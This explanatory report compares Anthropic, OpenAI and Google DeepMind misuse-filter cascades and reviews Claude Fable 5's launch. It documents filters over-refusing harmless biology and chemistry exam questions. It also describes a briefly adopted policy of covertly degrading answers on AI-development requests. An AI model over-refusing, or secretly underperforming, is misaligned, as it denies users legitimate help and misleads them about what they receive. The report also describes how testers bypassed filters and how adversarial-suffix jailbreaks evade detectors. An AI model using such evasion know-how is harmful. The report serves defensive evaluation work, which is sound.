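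The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the attacks were less alike than those of the two separate classifiers. All three learned from similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe reads the protected model's hidden states, while the others process the text themselves. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's raw scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also did better than the average of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The team picked the weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this can't have inflated the result much.

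The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on that model's hidden states scores every exchange as Claude writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a raw score of 1.5 (an 82% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (5%). The combined score is −0.525, or 37%. If the classifier had given 1 (73%), the combined score would have been 1.275, or 78%. The probe's score has slightly more than half the weight, so only a strongly opposing classifier score can override it, whereas in a simpler cascade the second stage alone determines the result.

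The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so more than 99% of escalated requests went through. Users would therefore see very few of the probe's false alarms, only those that the classifier repeats or does not outweigh.

Anthropic's cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier and uses about an eighteenth of the compute the classifier would use alone. Anthropic could have escalated less, since a cascade using about a hundredth of the classifier's compute stopped more attacks on the test exchanges than the classifier alone. The extra checks give the classifier a chance to catch attacks on which the probe is less certain.

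### What Anthropic's trials covered

The traffic figures come from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real requests without acting on them. The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so the share of harmless requests flagged can't have been much higher and may have been lower. We can't tell from this figure how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

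Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for attacks that the production system would miss. The one serious vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

The paid testers also found no such attack on the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system may have similar weaknesses that its testers lacked the time or tools to find. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking criteria, and raised the top reward to \$35,000. These changes probably made the later tests harder for the systems to withstand.

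The trials cover one subject area, and the published counts come from Anthropic's own programme, although outside groups including the UK AI Security Institute also tested versions of the system. A filter for fraud or cyberattacks could have a very different refusal rate, because harmful requests in those areas look more like everyday work. The team also found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound, so a provider copying the design has to test its complete service as well as the classifier.

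### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's first tier determines whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject and leaves the harder judgment of harm to the next tier. Cunningham and colleagues trace this arrangement to OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the safety reports published alongside its models. The GPT-5 card describes the first tier as a fast classifier that decides whether content is related to biology.

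OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Several topic classifiers scan every conversation. Some read the model's hidden states, and others are updated versions of those OpenAI used with earlier models. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier.

This rule raises recall, because a harmful message gets past the first tier only if every classifier misses it, but the classifiers' false alarms also accumulate. In Anthropic's weighted average, by contrast, a low score from one classifier can cancel a high score from the other.

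The second tier is a safety reasoner, a language model trained to compare a response with a detailed list of threats and block it if the risk is high. OpenAI says it is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the company's open-weight model for applying written policies.

OpenAI adds a further check for uses it considers higher-risk, which it first deployed with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. A classifier monitors GPT-6 Astra's hidden states for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When it finds them, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then resumes or blocks the answer, so a false alarm from the classifier only causes a pause.

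The limits also depend on the user. Approved security researchers and life-science organisations can get help that the system would block for others, while accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter refusals. OpenAI needs information about the user because a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot distinguish a hospital's security team from someone pretending to be one.

### How much OpenAI's monitors catch

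*GPT-5.6 Security* (Pignati, 2026) gives the recall figures from OpenAI's card for that model. Pignati works for NeuralTrust, which sells security products for AI agents. The complete monitoring system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases but only 81.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Pignati also gives 71.6% for cybersecurity prompts. If that figure covers prompts alone, checking the answers as well caught some of the cases that checking the prompts had missed.

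Cybersecurity is probably harder because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to fix it or exploit it, and both requests resemble ordinary coding. Neither recall figure measures the share of real misuse caught. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built its monitor tests from borderline production traffic, cases its investigators found, and synthetic examples, all chosen to be difficult. On such tests the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so OpenAI does not claim a better second tier in the newer model's card.

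An outside test measured the model and its filters together. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, gave GPT-6 Astra requests that a safe system should refuse and others that it should answer:

| System with its safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The newer system answered 17.1% of harmful requests, down from 33.8%, and refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. The results don't show how much of the change came from the filter and how much from the model's own training, because the test counted refusals by either one and treated evasive answers as refusals.

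SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with different safeguards switched on, which came closer to separating their effects. An early version with the biological classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in one benchmark about evading screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests.

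In this case the filters made up for a gap in the model's training that earlier models did not have. OpenAI tries to make this more likely by training refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two make different mistakes. One benchmark can't establish how often that works, but it shows why a provider should test the model with the filters off. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have seen perfect refusals and missed the gap.

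### Filtering by topic or by suspicion

A small classifier can usually recognise that a question is about biology more easily than it can judge whether it is dangerous, which is an advantage of filtering by topic first. If OpenAI changes its rules on which experiments the model may discuss, it can retrain the safety reasoner and leave the topic classifier alone. Anthropic's first-stage probe judges harm, so Anthropic would probably have to retrain the probe as well.

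The number of requests a topic filter sends to the second tier depends on what a service's users talk about. If 4% of a general chatbot's million requests concern biology, a perfect topic filter sends 40,000 of them to the second tier, fewer than the 55,000 that Anthropic's probe would send at its production rate. On a tutoring service for biology students, where 80% of requests might be on topic, the same filter would send 800,000 out of a million. A suspicion filter could avoid escalating most homework questions, but only if it can distinguish them from harmful requests. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science than the Haiku classifier did, so it may partly be detecting the topic itself.

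The two designs also differ in which classifier clears harmless requests. A topic filter passes on every biology question, so the safety reasoner alone has to clear the harmless ones. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the 40,000, 400 people get a refusal. A suspicion filter would have cleared many of those questions first, including some that the reasoner would have misjudged. Using two classifiers that make different mistakes therefore helps less when the first one looks only at the topic.

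An attacker has to hide the subject of a request from a topic filter and the intent from a suspicion filter. Stand-in words can hide the subject from a classifier that reads only text. They may work less well against one that reads the protected model's hidden states, because the model has to identify the real subject to give a useful answer. This is a plausible reason for OpenAI to use both kinds of topic classifier.

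### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also dates from January 2026. The team built probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, including earlier turns of a conversation, and the team leaves checking the model's answers to later work.

Its main difficulty was long input, because training on long prompts means moving many hidden states through memory. If each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, a single 100,000-token prompt takes up about 0.8 GB for one layer. Google DeepMind loaded the hidden states once and reused them throughout training. Anthropic's team preferred to recompute them as needed because it found that moving saved states out of fast memory took far longer than the computation.

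Google DeepMind therefore trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and kept long prompts, known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks for the final test. It compared several ways of turning token scores into a verdict:

| Probe | How it combines the tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear | Averages a simple score over all tokens |
| Moving average | Takes the highest point of a running average |
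| Small neural network | Processes each token's vector, then averages |
| Attention | Learns which tokens deserve more weight |
| MultiMax | Takes the strongest match for each of several learned signs |
| Rolling attention | Takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest |

In an attention probe, each token has a value $v_j$, which counts towards or against harm, and a relevance score $u_j$, which sets its weight. For a single set of learned weights, the verdict is

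$$f=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{u_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{u_j}}$$

The weights are relative, so a token counts for less as the text grows. Suppose one token's relevance score is 5 higher than every other token's, which gives it about 148 times the weight of each. It carries 23% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but only 0.15% in a 100,000-token prompt. The same dilution affects tokens that mark a text as harmless, which may help explain why the attention probe raised so many false alarms on long inputs.

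MultiMax avoids the problem by dropping the average. The rolling version keeps it but applies it to a few neighbouring tokens at a time:

$$f=\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}e^{u_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}e^{u_j}},\qquad w=10$$

The token in the example shares its window with nine others however long the prompt is, so text outside the window cannot dilute its effect. The team chose this version, with ten sets of learned weights, as the probe for its main results.

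The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for a better probe design. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve found a design that beat the older probes, with a probability above 95% when the team resampled the test results to allow for chance. The team also tried a simpler method. Probes trained from different random starting points varied a good deal, so the team trained many and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Probes chosen this way also tended to do better on the test data. Training many probes is practical for a provider because each one is so small.

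The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade from the probe to Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that roughly 2% of prompts went on to Flash. The cascade performed best when about 8% did. It uses the uncertainty rule, whereas Anthropic's cascade uses the suspicion rule.

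Besides a better way of combining tokens, the probes needed varied training data to handle other unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind's team reports that its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter and do not fully address jailbreaks, so a provider should not rely on hidden states alone to detect disguised requests. Anthropic is more optimistic, arguing that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. The two teams studied different subjects and protected different models, and Anthropic's human testers attacked the probe and classifier together, so their success rate does not show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

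### The three designs compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first stage reads | Prompts and answers, through the hidden states | Messages in the conversation, partly through hidden states | Prompts, through one layer's hidden states |
| What it looks for | Harmful exchanges | Sensitive subjects | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| What it escalates | Exchanges above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic | Anything that a topic classifier flags | Prompts with scores between two thresholds, about 8% in the best test |
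| Who decides escalated cases | Probe and Haiku classifier together | Safety reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Subjects covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Main published evidence | Compute, refusals on real traffic and attacks by human testers | Recall on difficult examples and outside tests of refusals | Error rates on test sets, including unfamiliar kinds of input |

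Google has deployed probes in Gemini, but the probes' reported error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the live system interrupts users. Anthropic's account is the most useful for planning a budget because it gives compute use, escalation rates and refusal rates for the same system.

The three companies' filters cannot be ranked from the published results because each company uses a different metric. Anthropic counts successful attacks per query, OpenAI reports the share of difficult cases caught, and Google DeepMind combines misses and false alarms into one weighted error. A fair comparison would test all the filters on the same harmful requests, with each filter set to flag the same share of the same harmless traffic.

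## False alarms in public use of Claude Fable 5

The production system that Anthropic described in January 2026 flagged about one request in 2,000. For Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June, the company deliberately chose filters that would stop harmless requests much more often. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 and differs mainly in its filters. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

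At launch, Claude Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). SC Media reported that they used a probe followed by a classifier. When the safeguards flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

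A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took that figure for a false positive rate, but it is the share of sessions with at least one flag, and some of those flags were correct. A session can also contain many requests. If a typical session has 20 requests and flags fall at random, a flag in 5% of sessions means about one flagged request in 400. A coding agent's session of 200 requests would then have a 40% chance of at least one flag. Real flags cluster by subject, so many users would never see one while others would see them often.

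### Why Anthropic chose to block harmless requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. The margin catches dangerous requests that the classifiers rate as slightly safer than they are, and it makes minor jailbreaks less useful.

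Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores above 0.5, and an attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 0.3. A harmful request that would have scored 0.7 now scores 0.4 and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would block that request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, it wants the classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work, such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. It wants them to allow debugging and other plainly benign work. The margin mostly affects requests in between, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction.

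In biology and chemistry, Anthropic began with a much cruder filter, which sent most requests to Opus 4.8, and planned to narrow it later. Its earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

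### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal report posted online in June, measured how often ordinary questions triggered false alarms. The testers sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard knowledge test, submitting each question separately through Claude Code.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
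| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the blocks came from Fable 5's filters and not from the testing software.

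One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium. Neither answer would help anyone make a weapon, so the filter evidently blocked the questions for their subject matter. That fits Anthropic's stated plan, so the test is better evidence of how broad the rules were than of how badly the classifier applied them. Unlike in OpenAI's design, the final classifier covered nearly the whole subject, so no later check could allow the giraffe question through.

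The cyber filter let through all 15 computer-security questions, which ask for textbook knowledge. Anthropic lists education among the uses this filter should allow. In real security work, however, routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently triggered a fallback, according to the practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US.

Each subject had only 15 questions, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. If the filter blocked high-school biology and virology questions at the same true rate, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate for those subjects could still be as high as about 7%. The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the testers picked, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's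 figure of under 5% of sessions.

The results also come from a single moment, and the filters were already changing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch but soon got a normal answer.

### What blocked answers did to benchmark scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the same filters affected larger-scale testing by the company Vals AI, which saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This supports the informal test's result for biology. The informal test saw no refusals on computer security, perhaps because it asked for textbook facts, while Vals AI asked for practical work.

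Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A block lowers the score only when Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of its tasks involve the filtered subjects.

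Artificial Analysis counted answers from the fallback model, which handled about 8% of the tasks in its index, so it scored a blend of two models. Counting blocks as failures instead measures what a customer gets without fallback. Neither method measures what Fable 5 can do by itself. Testers who used Claude Code also had to search a separate log to see which model had answered, because the answer text did not record the switch.

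### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, on requests that appeared aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage in Anthropic's system card. The service would quietly make Fable 5 less helpful instead of switching models. It could alter the prompt, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's hidden states in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

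The protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Ready, who trains small ranking models for a travel app, objected that a developer who gets bad advice about training code can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had taken effect. Other critics worried that academic researchers could no longer trust their own tests of the model.

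About a day after launch, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding a filter has a security benefit, because an attacker who doesn't know which wordings triggered it can't easily search for one that doesn't. But it also hides false alarms from the only people who could report them. Users then have reason to doubt far more than the 0.03%, since any weak answer on a related subject might be deliberate. With a visible fallback, a developer can rephrase the request, use another model or complain. The change did not address the objection from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI that Anthropic was restricting others' AI research while using its best model for its own.

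### One gap closed, more false alarms in coding

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

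Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Since attackers and defenders ask for similar things, a filter trained to stop one method of finding flaws will tend to flag ordinary programmers' requests as well.

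On Anthropic's own evidence, this change was not worthwhile for security, because it interrupted programmers more often to close a gap that offered attackers nothing new. It makes more sense as part of the effort to get the model back into use. It also shows how one well-publicised miss can lead to more false alarms, since governments notice a successful jailbreak more readily than a blocked debugging session.

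### The August rewrite and the later models

The largest reported improvement came from changing the rules that the classifier learns. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the company spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. The company then generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

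Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Opus 5. Safe and unsafe requests in these subjects are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

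If people kept asking the same questions, Anthropic's new classifier lets through at least 85% of the biology requests that previously triggered a fallback. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no before-and-after recall figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes the more permissive boundary, while Anthropic describes both.

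Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The 60% is also relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which the June retraining had made stricter. If that retraining had raised interruptions by 50%, for example, the reduction since Fable 5's launch would be 40%.

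The same announcement applies the 85% reduction only to how often the filters fire on harmless elementary biology and medical questions, whereas the August post applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. A biology student can expect that reduction under either reading, but the effect on total traffic is less certain.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. As of December 2026, most Claude applications still send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many queries in these fields are still rerouted this way, but it gives no rate.

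Anthropic also uses the scheme for other models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, dual-use biology requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and higher-risk cyber requests go from either model to Opus 4.8. Distillation attempts on either model get no substitute answer. Anthropic also considers how much it trusts the user's account, so identical requests may get different treatment.

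### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that the filters blocked before Fable 5 had written anything. It also reduced the cost of switching to a second model, which has to store the conversation afresh because it can't reuse the first model's stored intermediate results. Storing text costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading stored text costs a tenth of it (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic charged the lower rate after a switch, so for a 100,000-token conversation the customer paid the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary input tokens instead of at least 125,000.

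By September Anthropic had started charging for some blocked requests. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says customers pay for the input when the biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block a request before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If blocked requests are free, an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one gets through.

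Fable 5.1 costs \$10 per million input tokens, so a blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, and 100,000 attempts cost \$1,000. That would discourage casual attackers more than well-funded ones. A harmless user whose request is blocked pays for that request and then for the Opus answer, with a credit for the cost of switching. Anthropic charges for blocked requests only in the three areas where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Cyber requests blocked before any output remain free.

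If a filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for whatever Fable had already written, whichever classifier fired.

### Fallback compared with refusal

Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. The benchmark results support this for questions that Opus can handle. On GPQA Diamond, the score was nearly 38 percentage points higher with fallback to Opus than it would have been with refusals.

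The loss is larger on long, difficult tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a fallback, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. By that measure, falling back to Opus loses about 30% of Fable's value, compared with all of it for a refusal.

A lower cost per false alarm also justifies having more of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c$ the cost of flagging a harmless request and $m$ the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging the request is the better choice when

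$$p\,m>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+m}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the provider should refuse anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If flagged requests fall back to a weaker model instead, and this makes a false alarm only 30% as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.03%. Fallback therefore makes a wide safety margin easier to defend. This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker little useful help, so the provider has to test that model's safeguards too.

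A false alarm can also affect later answers, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the history at that point and may trigger the filter again. The filters check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's messages, so one paragraph in a downloaded document can move the session to the weaker model.

By default, API customers get a refusal rather than a fallback answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers must configure fallback on every request, including retries and calls made by subordinate agents. In the 120-question test, each block appeared as an error with no substitute answer. The testers noted that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several agents.

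### Was early release worth the false alarms?

Anthropic defends the launch by saying that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The dates support this, since the improved filter arrived two months after the launch. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, a student who asked about giraffes in June would have had to use Opus 4.8 anyway. People in fields that the filters rarely affected were able to use the stronger model in those months, except during the June suspension.

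Andrej Karpathy, who supported the release and had recently joined Anthropic, called the filters "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions from false alarms.

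The benefit of the wide margin is harder to measure. Anthropic reported that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch, but nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse the margin prevented. A narrower biology filter was workable by August, but we don't know how much danger a similar filter would have added in June.

On balance, there is a good case for releasing early with a broad, visible fallback, because most of the people the fallback inconvenienced were no worse off than they would have been without Fable. That reasoning doesn't justify the hidden restriction on AI development, which kept users from knowing when they were getting a weaker answer. It also doesn't fully address the complaint by Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, that the limits would hold back work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

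Professional biologists still face restrictions after the launch. Anthropic considers much of their work dual-use, so even a more accurate classifier would still send it to Opus. They can get access to the full model through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which checks who the user is.

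## Testing a filter before launch and watching it afterwards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that its biology filter would block many harmless questions. Most builders don't plan for such blocks, and a filter can have a good average score on a public benchmark and still produce many of them. Builders need to measure false alarms before launch, on the kind of traffic the filter will screen. They also need to keep looking for misses afterwards, because a harmful request that gets through looks like any other request in the logs.

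### An acceptance procedure

1. Write down the highest acceptable false positive rate, the lowest acceptable recall for each kind of harm, and the longest acceptable delay.
2. Set every candidate's threshold so that each flags the same small share of ordinary traffic, such as 1%. Compare their recall at those thresholds.
3. Send each candidate harmless questions from the sensitive subjects it has to police, and count those false alarms separately.
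4. Test each stage alone, then the cascade, then the complete service with the protected model behind it.
5. Run the filter silently on live traffic, logging what it would have blocked.
6. Turn on blocking for a small share of users, and extend it to the rest if the results match the silent run.

Setting the limits before testing makes it harder to excuse a weak result. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes that monitor AI agents, required at least 80% recall at false positive rates of both 5% and 10%. In one test, the monitor failed despite a high AUROC of 0.957, because it caught only 64% of cases at the 5% rate and 74% at the 10% rate.

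### Why accuracy and AUROC hide what matters

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that passes everything is 99.99% accurate. Accuracy can also mislead on a balanced benchmark, where a guard can score well while flagging far too many harmless requests. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter guard that reasons before giving its verdict. It averaged 80.6% accuracy and 76.9% recall, but it flagged 15.3% of harmless items. When they raised the threshold to hold false positives to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%.

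Without reasoning, recall at that threshold was 40.0%, although accuracy was lower. Na found a similar gap between a reasoning guard and a small encoder. A builder who chose by accuracy would have picked the worse guard for a service that can tolerate few false alarms.

A builder can take the filter's score from the probability a model gives to the word "unsafe", or ask the model to state its confidence. Chegini and colleagues found that using the probability worked much better at low false positive rates. On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

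AUROC is the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and 90% of that range lies above 10%, where few services would run a filter. In an invented example, filter A scores every harmful request above 95% of the harmless ones but below the other 5%. Filter B scores 90% of harmful requests above all the harmless ones, and scores the rest at random.

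| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 0% | 90% |
| Log-space AUROC, from 0.1% to 10% | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The last row uses the measure that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their 2025 study of re-used computation. It averages recall $R(F)$ over false positive rates $F$ from $a$ = 0.1% to $b$ = 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale:

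$$A_{\log}=\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b R(F)\,\frac{dF}{F}$$

The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They preferred this measure to recall at a single rate, which they found too noisy for comparing classifiers. A builder can move the range to suit the job. A first stage that escalates 5% of traffic needs good recall at rates near 5%, while a filter that blocks users outright may need a range below 0.1%.

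*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be with real detectors. The team used twelve families of published jailbreaks to test several detectors that read a model's internal signals. One, MTK, averaged an AUROC of 0.962 on Llama 3. It caught 74.2% of the attacks with its threshold set for 5% false positives, and 17.4% with it set for 1%.

The averages also obscured MTK's near-total failure on one family of attacks, which add a specially chosen string of text to a harmful request. At the 5% setting, MTK caught only 0.2% of these attacks, even though its AUROC on them was 0.918. On Llama 2, its recall on them jumped from 11% to 100% as the measured false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A builder therefore needs to measure recall for each kind of attack at several thresholds around the one the service will use.

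### Choosing the harmless test requests

Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, used 362 harmless items, so about four of them determined its threshold for a 1% false positive rate. A useful rule is to have about 100 harmless items above the threshold, which keeps the error in the measured rate to roughly a fifth of its value. That takes 10,000 harmless items for a rate of 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

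Those items should come from real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false positives on Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training chatbots. On real users' prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was applied to. Equally small samples of real prompts gave better thresholds, so the small size of the Dolly sample did not explain the increase.

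A single threshold can also produce far more false alarms for some users than for others. *Gate AI* describes a check that finds, for each data source, the threshold that would give the target false positive rate. A wide spread in these thresholds indicates the problem. An operator can run the same check by language or by customer. *Gate AI* sets its target at 1%, because above roughly that rate people start ignoring or bypassing a detector.

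Testing a filter only on ordinary traffic can miss a serious problem in a subject that few questions concern. If 1% of a service's questions concern biology and the filter blocks all of them, the overall false positive rate is still only about 1%. The 120-question test of Fable 5 exposed this kind of pattern with just 15 questions per subject. To compare two versions of a filter, a builder needs several hundred questions per subject, including some that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

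### From separate stages to live traffic

Builders can find where a cascade loses harmful requests by testing its stages separately, but they also need to test the stages together to see whether the second one helps. Cunningham and colleagues note that a cascade with a high first threshold can do worse than its first stage alone, because it treats everything it doesn't escalate as harmless. Builders should therefore compare the cascade with each of its stages at the same final false positive rate.

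The whole service can fail even when every classifier works. *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), from the podcast AI in Testing Daily, warns against testing with only one safe prompt and one bad prompt. It recommends a single multi-step test with a blocked question, a safe question whose answer the filter blocks, and a tool call that the user hasn't authorised. The app should recover from each without showing a broken screen or carrying out the tool call.

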